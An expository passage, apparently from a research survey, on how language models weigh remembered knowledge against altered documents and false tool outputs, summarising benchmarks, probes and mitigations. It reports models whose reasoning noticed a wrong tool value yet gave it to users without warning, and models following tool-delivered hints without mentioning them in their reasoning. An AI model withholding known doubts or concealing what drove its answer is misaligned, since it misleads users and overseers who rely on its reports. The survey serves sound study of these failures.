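Models also adopted the document's answer less often when they were more confident in their own. Wu and colleagues measured confidence as the average probability of the words in the closed-book answer, then fitted a straight line for each model and domain. The slopes ranged from −0.1 to −0.45. If a model's confidence rises from 20% to 80%, the predicted rate of following the document falls by 27 percentage points on the steepest line and 6 points on the shallowest. The effect was weaker for news than for dates. This is desirable,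 because the news stories were too recent for the models to answer questions about them properly from memory.

The researchers used this to make a simple correction. They compared the average word probability of the model's answer with the document and its closed-book answer, and kept the answer with the higher average. Overall accuracy rose in all three models where this comparison was possible, but the models also ignored correct documents somewhat more often.

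Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2025) scored the same behaviour in the opposite way in *FaithEval*. In their counterfactual task, the document is false and the model is marked correct for following it. They took about 1,000 multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren and had a language model write several paragraphs of invented support for a wrong answer to each. One question is why a tree branch floats on water. The passage describes iron-like compounds in wood and early shipbuilders who used magnetised timber, so the answer marked correct is that wood is magnetic. The prompt includes an instruction to use only the information in the passage.

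They tested 18 chat models released by September 2024 on this task and two others, one where the passage lacked the answer and one where it contained conflicting answers. The best models from seven organisations had combined scores between 30.3 and 76.8 out of 100, and larger models were not reliably better. The effect of size is hard to interpret in the counterfactual task, because small models may have no stored answer that conflicts with the passage.

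### The same conflict in different tasks

ClashEval and FaithEval each ask one kind of question, so they can't show whether a model adjusts when the job changes. Sun, Bai and Dredze kept the facts the same and varied the job. They first established what each model believed, for example that flying boulders made the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos. They then prepared a passage that agreed, one that contradicted the belief plausibly (the gravity of Mars made them) and one that contradicted it absurdly (aliens made them at a dance party). Each passage appeared in several tasks:

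| Task | What the model should do |
|---|---|
| Copying | Extract the sentence that answers the question |
| Passage only | Answer from the passage and ignore its own beliefs |
| Memory only | Answer from its own knowledge and ignore the passage |
| Both | Report its own answer and the passage's |
| Retrieval | Read an agreeing and a contradicting passage, then report both answers |

Contradiction had little effect on copying, but it lowered the scores of all six models in the other tasks. The models were GPT-5.2 and five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

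GPT-5.2 showed the clearest pattern. In the memory-only task, its accuracy was 89.2% with an agreeing passage, 71.8% with an absurd one and 33.7% with a plausible one. The plausible passage led it to abandon answers it had been told to keep. In the passage-only task, its accuracy was about 31 points lower with absurd passages than with agreeing ones, so it also ignored some passages it had been told to follow. A single figure for how much GPT-5.2 relies on context would not show both errors.

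The 33.7% seems to conflict with Jeripity Venkata's finding that GPT-5.5 adopted a false sentence only 6% of the time when told to use its own knowledge. However, the two studies used different models and different tests. Jeripity Venkata used a one-sentence document and a prompt warning that it might contain errors. The plausible passages from Sun, Bai and Dredze were full texts from datasets in which a question can have more than one acceptable answer. Some of GPT-5.2's "errors" may therefore have been reasonable changes of answer, although they still broke the instruction.

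The researchers also tested whether reasons are more effective than repetition. They either added an explanation of why the contradicting passage was right or repeated the passage to about the same length. The table shows results for retrieval answers that were wrong, averaged over the models.

| Contradicting passage | Only the model's own answer | Only the contradicting answer | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
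| Shown once | 37.4% | 23.1% | 39.4% |
| With an explanation | 35.7% | 23.2% | 41.1% |
| Repeated | 14.6% | 48.1% | 37.4% |

The explanation had almost no effect, while repetition doubled the share of errors in which the model reported only the contradicting answer. This matters for web search, where many sites may copy the same false statement from each other.

### Warning a model about wrong documents

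If models follow false documents by default, a warning in the prompt might help. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, altered the documents for 2,250 questions and counted only the factually correct answer as right. They compared an ordinary prompt with one that told the model to override the document when it conflicted with established facts. A third method had the model work in five steps:

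1. State the answer that the document supports.
2. State its own answer.
3. Compare the two.
4. If they differ, find the claim responsible and check it against established history or science.
5. Give a final answer.

The table shows accuracy for Gemini 2.5 Flash on four kinds of alteration.

| Method | Name swapped | Fact contradicted | Date shifted | Distractor added | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
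| No document | 43.7% | 40.7% | 50.0% | 44.4% | 44.7% |
| Ordinary prompt | 58.4% | 56.0% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 63.0% |
| Told to override | 79.3% | 75.4% | 70.0% | 69.2% | 73.5% |
| Five steps | 88.0% | 83.2% | 71.3% | 69.9% | 78.1% |

The instruction to override produced most of the improvement, and the five steps added more only for swapped names and contradicted facts. Gemini did better with an altered document than with none, so many of the altered documents must still have contained useful information. With swapped names, the five steps brought accuracy to twice its closed-book level, which stored knowledge alone is unlikely to explain. The model may have worked out the right answer from the unaltered parts of the document. A high score is therefore not a reliable measure of how often a model answered from memory instead of the evidence.

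Gemini also wrote the alterations, which may have made them unusually effective against it. Three Claude models scored between 76.0% and 79.4% with the ordinary prompt and gained 2.2 to 4.6 points from the five steps. Chen and colleagues then cut the written steps short or inserted mistakes into them. Only Gemini's accuracy was highly sensitive to these changes, so the Claude models' written steps may have had little influence on their final answers.

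In a harsher test, the researchers supplied passages asserting popular misconceptions, such as that knuckle cracking causes arthritis. With the ordinary prompt, Gemini's accuracy was 15.0%. The researchers describe this test as a worst case, since a real search would rarely return only the misconception.

### Medical trials of impossible treatments

A model can also be too sensitive to its evidence. Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, started with 203 questions that ask whether a treatment raises an outcome, lowers it or makes no difference. Each question comes with reports of the relevant clinical trials. The researchers replaced the treatment, in both the question and the reports, with one of four things:

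- an invented word, such as "blirbex"
- a real drug for a different condition
- an everyday object, such as a bowling ball
- a poison or illegal drug, such as mustard gas or heroin

Removing three failed items left 809 altered questions. Nine models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini, answered these questions and could choose "uncertain".

The models chose "uncertain" more often for the altered treatments without the trial reports than with them, so they had some ability to detect that something was wrong. With the reports, they answered much as they did for the real treatments. A prompt encouraging scepticism helped a little, but the altered treatments still raised each model's average rate of "uncertain" answers by less than 13 percentage points. Neither size nor medical training made a model noticeably more cautious.

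The written reasoning rarely mentioned that the evidence was implausible. One response calculated a percentage for the "ladder" group of patients without comment. Another suggested that the SIM card in a trial might be some flat, absorbable material. With the reports present, up to 80% of responses about poisons gave no sign that anything was odd. The researchers also had another model flag implausible evidence in advance, but this made responses only slightly more uncertain.

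Mo and colleagues trained a linear probe to tell ordinary objects from medical treatments using the internal states of a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, then tracked how it classified the word "toaster". After about six mentions in the trial reports, the probe consistently classified "toaster" as a treatment. Scattering the word through random medical sentences did not have this effect. The result covers a single word in one small model, but it fits the way the answers changed.

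These passages came from substitution, the method that had made earlier models seem to keep to their stored answers. Their incoherence hardly seemed to matter, probably because the substitution did not change the correct answer. If the original trials found that a drug lowered blood pressure, the altered ones found that a toaster did, and "lower" is right in both cases. The only stored knowledge that competes with that answer is a general sense that the question is absurd. The question also asks what the given studies found, so "lower" is an accurate reading of them, but the models failed by giving it without any warning. Mo and colleagues do not say what a model should do with every such document, but a doctor who read that heroin had improved patients' health would at least question the report.

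### Documents that nobody altered

All of these conflicts were made on purpose. In *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024) looked for natural ones. They asked models questions from six datasets without any document, kept the questions where the model's answer was wrong and contradicted the document, and then supplied the document. In one case, a model answered that Nikola Tesla caught malaria in 1873, but according to the passage he caught cholera. The table shows the results for Llama 2 7B. The last three columns are shares of the conflicts.

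| Dataset | Questions with a conflict | Kept the old answer | Switched to the right answer | Gave another wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 54% | 1.4% | 79.6% | 19.0% |
| SQuAD | 67% | 0.4% | 90.3% | 9.3% |
| NewsQA | 82% | 0.8% | 72.0% | 27.1% |
| TriviaQA | 33% | 3.4% | 79.3% | 17.3% |
| SearchQA | 28% | 2.2% | 61.5% | 36.3% |
| HotpotQA | 69% | 1.3% | 79.6% | 19.0% |

The highest rate of keeping the old answer among the three main models was 6.2%, far below the rates Longpre and colleagues reported. This comparison makes the newer models look better than it should, for two reasons. First, the study included only wrong answers, which a model is likely to hold less firmly than right ones. Second, it counted the old answer as kept only if the model repeated it exactly, so a reworded version would fall in the last column. Even so, the models usually corrected their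 answers when given an accurate document, and they misread the document more often than they ignored it.

Kortukov and colleagues also found that models were more likely to keep the old answer when it appeared somewhere in the document. If Tesla's biography mentioned malaria in another chapter, for example, the model would more likely repeat "malaria". Leftover traces of the old answer therefore seem to affect models' answers with real documents as well as with substituted ones.

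That study assumes the search has already found the right document, but real searches are less reliable. *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues, 2024) collected 1,329 claims from fact-checking sites and searched the web for evidence about each one. Paid annotators judged whether each of the 5,490 resulting passages supported or refuted the claim. Half were insufficient or took no clear position, so at most about half could have contradicted a model's belief.

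The closed-book judgement of Llama 3.1 8B conflicted with 58.1% of the passages that clearly supported a claim. Its judgement conflicted with 97.4% of the supporting passages in CounterFact, a dataset built from templates, and with 71.2% of the refuting passages in ConflictQA, the dataset from Xie and colleagues. The 58.1% rate is still high, perhaps partly because the claims people send to fact-checkers are usually doubtful.

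Hagström and colleagues measured how far each passage moved the probabilities of "true", "false" and "none". For each answer *t*, they divided the change by the largest change possible in that direction:

Δ(*t*) = (new − old) / (1 − old) if the probability rose, and (new − old) / old if it fell.

Their score measures each change in probability as a fraction of the largest change possible. It adds the changes that the passage should cause, subtracts those it should not, and divides by three. Suppose a model gives "true" a probability of 0.6, "false" 0.3 and "none" 0.1, and a refuting passage changes these to 0.3, 0.65 and 0.05. The probability of "false" rose by half the amount it could have, and the other two fell by half the amount they could have, so the score is 0.5. A negative score means that the passage moved the probabilities in the wrong direction overall.

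Several effects found with artificial passages were weaker or absent with passages from the web. Refuting passages often had negative scores in the artificial datasets, but web passages rarely did. Supporting passages from the web also had less influence than artificial ones. The number of words a supporting passage shared with the claim was the best predictor of its influence in ConflictQA, but it predicted very little for web passages. References to outside sources made little difference in either. With both artificial and web passages, Llama followed long refuting passages less than short ones.

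The best predictors of how closely the models followed the real passages were broader facts about where the passages came from. Both models followed refuting passages more closely when these came from fact-checking sites. Articles on such sites tend to address the claim directly and in assertive language, so several small advantages may combine to produce this effect. These correlations come from two small models on one kind of task and cannot identify the cause. Real search results can also contradict each other. *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (2024) studies this problem using web searches for unambiguous questions.

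### What decides which source wins

Plausibility and confidence are difficult to separate, because a model that is confident in the right dose also treats other doses as implausible. Familiarity is easier to measure from outside the model. Jeripity Venkata had models answer a question, then showed them a false sentence in the next message and asked again. Claude switched to the false answer 95.3% of the time for the third of subjects with the fewest Wikipedia views, and 71.7% of the time for the third with the most. The corresponding rates were 94.6% and 71.0% for GPT-5.5, and 84.6% and 53.8% for Llama 4 Maverick.

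Familiarity does not affect every model this way. Fouilhé and colleagues used word frequency to estimate how often each country's name appeared in the models' training data. In 17 of 31 models, answers clearly favored the capital learned in training over the one supplied more often when the country's name was common. The largest model, Qwen3-32B, showed no such trend. It may have been trained on so much text that it firmly stores the capitals of even rarely mentioned countries, or word frequency may be a poor guide to what was in its training data.

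Larger models also tend to keep their stored answers more often. In the same study, the correlation between size and the rate of stored answers was 0.53, though the smallest models often had no stored answer to keep. Du, Kümpel and colleagues, who counted only facts that each model knew, still found the trend in the Llama and Gemma families. Further training after the initial stage had no consistent effect. It lowered the rate of stored answers by an average of 12.7 points in Qwen3 models and raised it by 20.9 points in the Instruct versions of Ministral.

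The way evidence is presented can matter as much as the facts in it. Given one passage supporting its stored answer and one opposing it, Llama 2 7B gave that answer 33.3% of the time when the supporting passage came first and 82.8% when it came last. The order hardly affected GPT-4. Du, Kümpel and colleagues compared phrasings and found that models followed a false statement more than average when it used formal language, an appeal to authority, an emotional appeal or the tone people use with children. "Suppose London is the capital of France" also ranked high, but a model that then answers "London" may only be answering within the hypothetical. Questions and hedged statements had less influence. The influence of authority may not extend to ordinary documents, since references to outside sources mattered little in the web passages.

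Claude and GPT-5.5 followed a false sentence less often after giving their own answer, though the earlier answer may not be the cause. Claude's rate fell from 99.1% when the sentence came alone to 85.1%, and GPT-5.5's fell from 98.4% to 84.0%. Jeripity Venkata attributes the drop to the models' commitment to their earlier answers. But the message with the false sentence also said that a new source disagreed, which could by itself have made the models less likely to follow it. When a single message reminded GPT-5.5 of its earlier answer without mentioning a disagreeing source, it followed the false sentence 98.2% of the time.

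The task had the largest effect in that study, and the instruction about which source to use also determined whether the subject's fame mattered. Fame made almost no difference when models had to use only the document. When they had to use their own knowledge, Llama adopted the false answer for 55.9% of obscure subjects and 27.3% of famous ones. Gemini followed the false sentence by default, but an instruction could change this. It followed the sentence 96.0% of the time even after committing to its own answer, but only 11.8% of the time when told to rely on what it knew.

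## Results with tool outputs

Models that call tools often repeat a false output, even on questions they answer correctly without the tool. How often this happens depends on the tool, how easily the model could check the output, and the instructions in the prompt.

### What a tool call adds

An agent usually gets information by choosing a tool and writing a request. The result is structured and often includes a record number or a timestamp. If the result looks wrong, the agent can call the tool again or try another one, whereas a model given a document in its prompt usually can't.

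*Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs* (Cheng, Pan and Amiri, 2025) argues that tool outputs differ more deeply from documents, because a model can analyse inconsistencies in a document but must accept a tool's output as it is. But nothing about agents requires a model to accept the output. The system normally adds it to the model's input as text, which the model can question or ignore.

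The tool-result format can still make a claim look better supported than it is. *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (2026) gives the example of an agent that writes an unchecked note about a customer. Four days later, the same customer comes up in a new session, and the memory store returns the note, still unchecked, as a tool result with an identifier and a timestamp.

A well-formed result also contains fewer signs of a fault. *Tools Fail* (2024) used a broken calculator to test whether models detect such "silent" errors. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) tested six models, which reported a problem in 91.3% of trials with an error message but in only 58.8% of trials where the output looked normal but was false. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where nothing was wrong, so some of the reports in the 58.8% were probably right by chance.

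### False results from three tools

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested 14 models with three tools and changed what the tools returned.

The models answered 418 factual questions using web search, and they could search repeatedly. Another model rewrote the search results to support a plausible false answer, such as that Olaf Scholz, Germany's former chancellor, is still in office.

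The next tool was a *sub-agent*, a second model that reads a document and reports back. The models had to summarise papers and novels, and each report contained one false central claim. One of these claims was that the Transformer, the neural network design behind most language models, uses convolution instead of attention.

The last tool, a code executor, ran the models' Python code on 300 arithmetic problems, such as finding the logarithm of 637.1 to base 2.5. The researchers multiplied or divided every number in the output by a factor between 1.01 and 2, and reversed the numbers' signs in half of the problems.

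The *adoption rate* is the share of cases in which false content from the tool appears in the final answer. The *override rate* is the adoption rate on questions that the model answers correctly without the tool, which here means in at least two of three attempts. The table shows averages over the 14 models.

| Tool | Accuracy without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
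| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

The override rate is better evidence of overreliance than the adoption rate, because a model that can't answer a question on its own has little choice but to use the tool. For web search, the adoption rate may also include false answers that the model would have given without the tool, because many of them were once true and could match its outdated information. The override rate excludes those cases.

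Even the override rate is hard to interpret for the sub-agent, because a third of the documents were papers published after the models' training data ended. A model that described one of these papers correctly without the tool must have guessed, probably from the title. The override rate was 18.8% for the older papers, which the models could have known.

Some false outputs were much less plausible. When the researchers replaced the answer in the search results with the answer to an unrelated question, so that a result might name "11" as the German chancellor, the models adopted the unrelated answer in 12.6% of cases. They adopted invented names such as "Teslan Fengrave", or absurd numbers and dates, in 36.9% of cases. An invented name is at least the right kind of answer, and a model may treat it as the name of someone who became known after its training ended.

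The models also adopted the code executor's false results far more often when the sign was right (56.3%) than when it was wrong (14.7%). Some models rarely adopted false results from one tool but often adopted them from another. Muse Glimmer-30B, for example, adopted 4.9% of the false calculations but 67.7% of the false search answers. Four GPT models solved 85 to 94% of the arithmetic problems without the tool, but with it they gave the false result on 49 to 60% of the problems they had solved without it.

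Larger models generally adopted less false content, but *When the Tool Decides* (2026) found that stronger agents copied one tool's output more completely, even though they could have done better by other means. The tool was a graph neural network, a specialised model that makes predictions from the links between items.

Yang and colleagues also gave 90 of the search questions to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6. Adoption rates were between 49% and 59%, and override rates between 33% and 40%. Each model answered each question only once with the tool and once without it, so these figures are imprecise. The 95% interval for Sonnet's override rate runs from 14% to 55%.

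False outputs could do more damage in longer tasks. Some agents had to look up a fact and then use it in a calculation. They solved more than 98% of these problems with correct outputs. When both tools returned false values, accuracy fell to 26.2% with a sub-agent and 19.8% with web search. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) likewise found that persistently misleading outputs can leave an agent worse off than getting no information from its tools.

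The highest override rate, 91.9%, came from questions about long texts, where one decisive sentence in the sub-agent's report was false. But the models scored only 40.3% on these four-option questions without the report, so many of the correct answers that the report overrode were probably guesses.

*ToolGate* (2026) found a much lower rate in a study of images. It examined 309 cases in which a vision-language agent had the right answer before a tool gave it a wrong output. The agent's answer became wrong in 43 of them, or 13.9%. The wrong outputs were the tools' own mistakes, and a model judged which outputs were wrong. Two rounds of that judging disagreed on 35% of the cases, so the 13.9% figure is rough.

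### When it makes sense to trust a tool

Following a search result is often sensible when the answer changes over time. Suppose a model's memory of this month's league leader is right 20% of the time and a web search is right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent and the two disagree, the search is 36 times as likely to be right as the memory. A model cannot detect that a researcher has altered the results.

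In the tests by Yang and colleagues, models adopted the altered tool results more often for facts that change faster, at a rate of 59.7% for facts that never change, 66.1% for those that change slowly and 76.6% for those that change fast. But the override rate, which is how often models gave up an answer they could get right on their own, was between 53% and 57% for all three. For example, all 14 models could name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II after reading the altered results, even though no recent news could have changed the answer.

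Even a model that can solve an arithmetic problem itself is behaving reasonably if it defers to a Python interpreter before looking at the result, because a real interpreter almost never miscalculates. If the interpreter is right 99.9% of the time and the model 93%, the odds are about 75 to 1 in favour of the interpreter when their answers differ.

High adoption is harder to justify once the model has seen the result, because arithmetic can be checked. The sum of two positive numbers cannot be negative, and a rough estimate reveals most large errors. The models seem to do some checking, since they adopted 13.0% of false results for addition, compared with 57.1% for logarithms. But when the researchers changed the results by factors of about 2 to 101, again reversing half of the signs, the models still adopted 24.5% of these false results.

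The prompt may explain part of this. It told the models to use the tool to solve the problem, which a model could take as an instruction to report the tool's number.

Calling the tool again was also less useful than usual. Nearly every model called the code executor more often when its outputs were false, but the researchers altered every output for a given problem by the same factor, so rerunning a calculation would give the same wrong number. A model could have exposed the fault by printing a constant such as 2, which would also have come out wrong. Repeated searches had a similar problem because the researchers also altered the results of new queries.

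### Doubts that do not reach the user

The extra calls suggest that the models sometimes detected a problem. To look for more direct evidence, Yang and colleagues examined the reasoning that came before answers containing a false value. The clearest results come from two Qwen models whose full reasoning was available:

| Code executor, false value in the answer | Qwen3-30B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|
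| Reasoning mentions a conflict or problem | 87.9% | 96.0% |
| Reasoning mentions the correct value | 73.0% | 64.2% |
| Final answer warns the user | 0 of 355 | 12 of 173 |

In most of these cases, the model's reasoning contained the right number but its answer gave the tool's number, which is the reverse of prior dominance.

The researchers examined only runs that ended in a false answer, so the percentages do not show how often doubt fails to help. In other runs, the same doubts may have led the model to the right answer. The first row also counts complaints about rounding or formatting. For the GPT and Gemini models, the researchers had only summaries of the reasoning, and many runs had no summary. The GPT summaries mentioned a conflict in fewer than 15% of cases, but a summary can easily leave out a doubt.

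Across web search and the code executor, 4.2% of the answers that contained false content warned the user about it. Most of those warnings came from Muse Glimmer-30B, which warned the user in 53.3% of its search answers that contained false content. Without that model, the rate was 1.5%.

The researchers also trained linear probes on the hidden states of three open-weight models, recorded just after the first output from the code executor. The probes separated false outputs from true ones almost perfectly, with AUCs of at least 0.993, even though the models had accepted both. This might mean that the models' hidden states represented the errors. But the probes could instead have detected a side effect of the alteration, such as extra digits after the decimal point.

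Steering the models with the average difference between the two kinds of hidden state had limited success. At the best setting for Qwen3-30B, adoption fell from 58% to 45% on 100 problems, while accuracy rose only from 23% to 29%.

### Conflicts in which the right source is known

As with documents, a fair test also needs cases in which the tool is right and the model's memory is wrong.

Cheng and colleagues looked for conflicts that arise naturally. They asked each model to answer a question using only its memory, then using only tools, and counted a conflict whenever the answers differed. They could only tell afterwards which answer was right. Conflicts ranged from 14.1% of questions for GPT-4o to 83.2% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model adapted for tool use.

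These rates partly measure how well a model uses its tools. A model may choose the wrong tool or enter the wrong numbers, and either mistake counts as a conflict. On 38.1% of questions, the small Llama model's answer from memory was right and its answer with tools was wrong. The reverse was true on 1.2%. Poor tool use seems a more likely explanation for this gap than missing information in the tools.

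The researchers then showed each model both of its answers and asked it to resolve the conflict. GPT-4o was wrong in 41.7% of cases where only its memory had been right, and in 41.9% of cases where only the tool had been right. These rates are similar, but cases where only memory had been right made up just 2.7% of the questions. The paper also describes the 41.7% elsewhere as a share of all outputs, which makes the figure hard to interpret.

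Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues (2026), in *MemToC*, decided in advance whether the tool would be right. Their benchmark has 542 questions with verified answers, and the test works as follows:

1. Ask the model for its closed-book answer, and require a best guess.
2. Check whether that answer is correct.
3. Tell the model that it has called a tool, show it a correct or false output, and ask the question again.
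4. Compare the final answer with the verified answer, the closed-book answer and the tool's output.

A model was asked who played Colonel Potter in the television series MASH and correctly answered Harry Morgan. When the tool returned McLean Stevenson, who played a different commander, the model changed its answer to Stevenson.

The researchers also ran two controls, one in which the tool returned an error message and one in which it returned nothing. With four conditions and three wordings of the instructions, there were 6,504 test cases. The table shows the results for four instruction-tuned models, averaged over the wordings.

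| Model | Kept a correct answer against a false output | Followed a correct output when memory was wrong | Repeated a false output when memory was also wrong | Declined to answer after a tool error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.1% | 93.1% | 78.6% | 84.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 9.2% | 86.3% | 79.4% | 99.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6.5% | 91.8% | 86.0% | 80.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 10.9% | 86.0% | 78.4% | 73.9% |

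The models followed the tool's output most of the time, whether it was right or wrong. The averages exclude a fifth model, Llama 3.1 8B without instruction tuning, because it gave too few usable answers under two of the wordings. Two annotators read 120 responses that the five models gave to false tool outputs and found none that acknowledged a disagreement with the model's own knowledge.

Some of the correct closed-book answers may have been guesses. When the researchers allowed Qwen to reply "UNKNOWN" in a pilot test, it did so on 104 of 107 questions. It is more reasonable for a model to abandon a forced guess than a confident answer when a tool output contradicts it. Even so, a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, kept only 21% of its correct answers. After a tool error, it declined 44% of the time, less often than the smaller models.

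The results of the error control depended on which error message the model received. Qwen declined to answer 89% of the time after a message that the service was "unavailable", but 43% of the time after a timeout or a permission error. Declining isn't always the best response, because a model can sometimes answer correctly without the tool. On questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly closed-book, it gave the same answer 35% of the time after a permission error and 9% of the time after the "unavailable" message.

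Changing the wording of the instructions moved a model's rate of keeping correct answers by 7 to 15 percentage points. Qwen had the highest rate of the four models with one wording and the lowest with another, so the table should not be read as a ranking. Changes to the benchmark had a larger effect. The 70B model's rate fell from 83.7% on an earlier version to 21.3% on the released one.

Varlamov and colleagues also used a method similar to the logit lens to check whether the models' own answers were still present internally. When Llama 3.1 8B repeated a false output, its closed-book answer typically still ranked first among the possible next words at one or more of the layers they read. The closed-book answer ranked second in Gemma but below 26,000th in Qwen. Llama and Gemma therefore probably still had the stored answer when they repeated the false output, but a high rank does not show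 that the stored answer affected the response.

### The same content in a different format

Yang and colleagues tested whether models are more likely to adopt false content when it comes from a tool. They gave six models the same kinds of false content in three ways. The table shows the adoption rates.

| Content | Returned by a tool | Supplied by the user | Supplied as retrieved context |
|---|---|---|---|
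| Search results | 75.4% | 77.4% | 82.7% |
| Document summaries | 39.0% | 36.7% | 37.4% |
| Calculations | 40.2% | 1.8% | 3.8% |

The model was no more likely to adopt search results or summaries when a tool delivered them. It adopted the results of calculations far more often when they came from a tool, but the format was not the only thing that changed. With the code executor, the model was told to use the tool, wrote the code itself and could take several steps. In the other two conditions, it received a number and no tool, so it could solve the problem itself.

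*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a closer comparison by keeping the wrong value fixed and changing only its apparent source. All nine models tested on arithmetic adopted wrong answers more often when a tool supplied them than when a user did. The tool's name made little difference, but a user who described carrying out a calculation had more influence than one who merely stated the answer.

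When Varlamov and colleagues presented a tool's output as a passage from a document search, Qwen repeated false values 35 points less often and Llama 3.1 8B 11 points less often. The other three models showed no clear change. Llama also followed correct values 12 points less often, so it seems to have relied less on passages in general. Qwen followed correct values 25 points less often, a smaller drop than for false values, which suggests that it both relied less on passages and became somewhat more selective.

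The format may also affect what a model discloses. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) gave 15 models hints about a user's preferences, taken from sources such as emails and notes. In 74 of 75 comparisons, the models followed a hint without mentioning it in their reasoning more often when it came through a tool than when it came from the user. The typical gap ranged from about 5 points for a profile summary to 15 for notes.

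*Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* points out that a tool result differs from ordinary text in several ways at once. Even in comparisons like these, a difference in adoption therefore does not by itself show that models trust the tool channel more.

### Reducing reliance on false outputs

Prompts and labels helped a little. Yang and colleagues told six models to check further whenever a result conflicted with what they knew. Adoption of false outputs fell from 75.4% to 70.0% for web search and from 40.2% to 30.4% for the code executor, with almost no loss of accuracy when the outputs were correct. In another test, they attached reliability labels to the search results and told the models to consider the labels. The models still adopted 70.3% of false answers labelled "low", compared with 74.9% of those labelled "high".

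Further training had larger effects in the study by Varlamov and colleagues. They trained models on equal numbers of correct and incorrect outputs, with the verified answer as the target for both. They used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce the right answer, and direct preference optimisation, in which it learns to prefer the right answer to a wrong one. They counted training as a success only if the model kept more of its correct answers and showed no detectable drop in following correct outputs.

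Both methods succeeded with Llama and Gemma and failed with Qwen and Mistral. The table shows the changes after supervised fine-tuning, in percentage points.

| Model | Keeping correct answers | Following correct outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +14.3 | No clear change |
| Gemma 2 9B | +17.0 | +5.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | No improvement | +5.9 |
| Mistral 7B | +41.8 | −27.6 |

Mistral had the largest gain in the first column, but mainly because it became less likely to use tools at all. After a tool error, it also declined to answer 57.7 points less often than before. Gemma improved in both columns, so it must have become better at telling when to trust the tool.

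Prompting involved similar trade-offs. With a one-sentence warning that tools can be wrong, Llama kept its correct answers 13 percentage points more often, but it followed correct tool outputs 7 points less often and declined to answer after errors 61 points less often. When it was told to report any disagreement, and to withhold its answer if it could not tell which side was right, its use of correct outputs fell from 88% to 24%.

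Of the 20 combinations of model and method, including prompting and training, 19 made the model less likely to decline to answer when the tool failed or the question had no answer. The success of training also depended on how the instructions were worded, and only Gemma with supervised fine-tuning met the researchers' standard under all three versions.

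## What these tests cannot show

A conflict item shows what one model did with one altered piece of evidence under one prompt. People usually want to draw broader conclusions, such as whether the model uses the evidence in ordinary documents or whether next year's model will be more reliable. Test results support some of these conclusions much better than others.

### When the evidence agrees with the prior

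Conflict items do not directly show how a model answers in ordinary cases, where the evidence agrees with what the model remembers. Most pictures of dogs show four legs, for example, and most documents about France name Paris as the capital. A model might answer from memory by default and examine a picture closely only when something looks odd. It would do well on altered pictures, but its answer of "four" for a normal dog would not depend on the legs in the picture.

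*When Context Leads but Parametric Memory Follows in Large Language Models* (2024) directly studies how well answers agree with the context. The researchers gave models contexts of 20 different lengths on each topic and asked an open question. They counted each sentence of an answer as contextual knowledge if it followed from the context, and as stored knowledge otherwise. This shows how much a model adds to the material it receives, but it can't identify the source of a sentence that the model would have written without the context.

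Probabilities are more informative. Ma and colleagues calculate a *visual information gain*, which is the log odds of the right answer with the picture minus the log odds without it. They used it on conflict items, but it works for ordinary pictures too. Suppose a model gives "four" a probability of 0.95 without a picture and 0.99 with a picture of a normal dog. The gain is

ln(0.99/0.01) − ln(0.95/0.05) = 1.65,

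so the picture multiplied the odds of "four" by about five, although the answer stayed the same. The model may have become surer only because it recognised a dog. To check, the tester can hide the legs behind a fence and leave the rest of the dog visible. If the gain is just as large, the model did not need to see the legs.

Replacing an item's evidence with another item's also works with ordinary material, but a model can pass that test by detecting the mismatch. Internal measurements may eventually help. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) notes that researchers can currently use signals found inside a model to steer it between relying on context and relying on memory, but that this leaves open whether the model uses those signals when nobody interferes.

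Some answers may have no single source. If a model counts a dog's four legs and also remembers that dogs have four, either would have been enough to produce the answer. The tester can then establish only whether the answer would have changed if the number of legs had been different, and a conflict item is still the best tool for that.

### Copying a value or working it out

A false passage usually contains its answer as a word the model can copy. If the passage states that the Mercedes-Benz star has four points, a model can answer "four" by finding the number next to the right name. An altered photograph contains no such word, so the model has to find and count the points. This may be one reason models follow false sentences almost every time but miscount so many altered pictures.

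*Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models* (2024) traced which words in a context affected the answer. When a model copied from the context, the words of the answer had the largest effect, while those naming the subject and the relation had almost none. The researchers suggest that the model first checks whether the context is relevant and then copies the matching words.

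In *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026) gave models a passage containing a false claim about a celebrity, building or artwork. The prompt either named the subject or showed a picture of it, which added the step of recognizing the subject. The researchers kept only cases where the model could identify the subject and knew the true fact. The table shows how often each model gave an artwork's true artist instead of the one named in the passage.

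| Model | Artwork named in text | Artwork shown in a picture |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 6% | 37% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 13% | 7% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26% | 75% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 37% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 24% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 15% | 24% |

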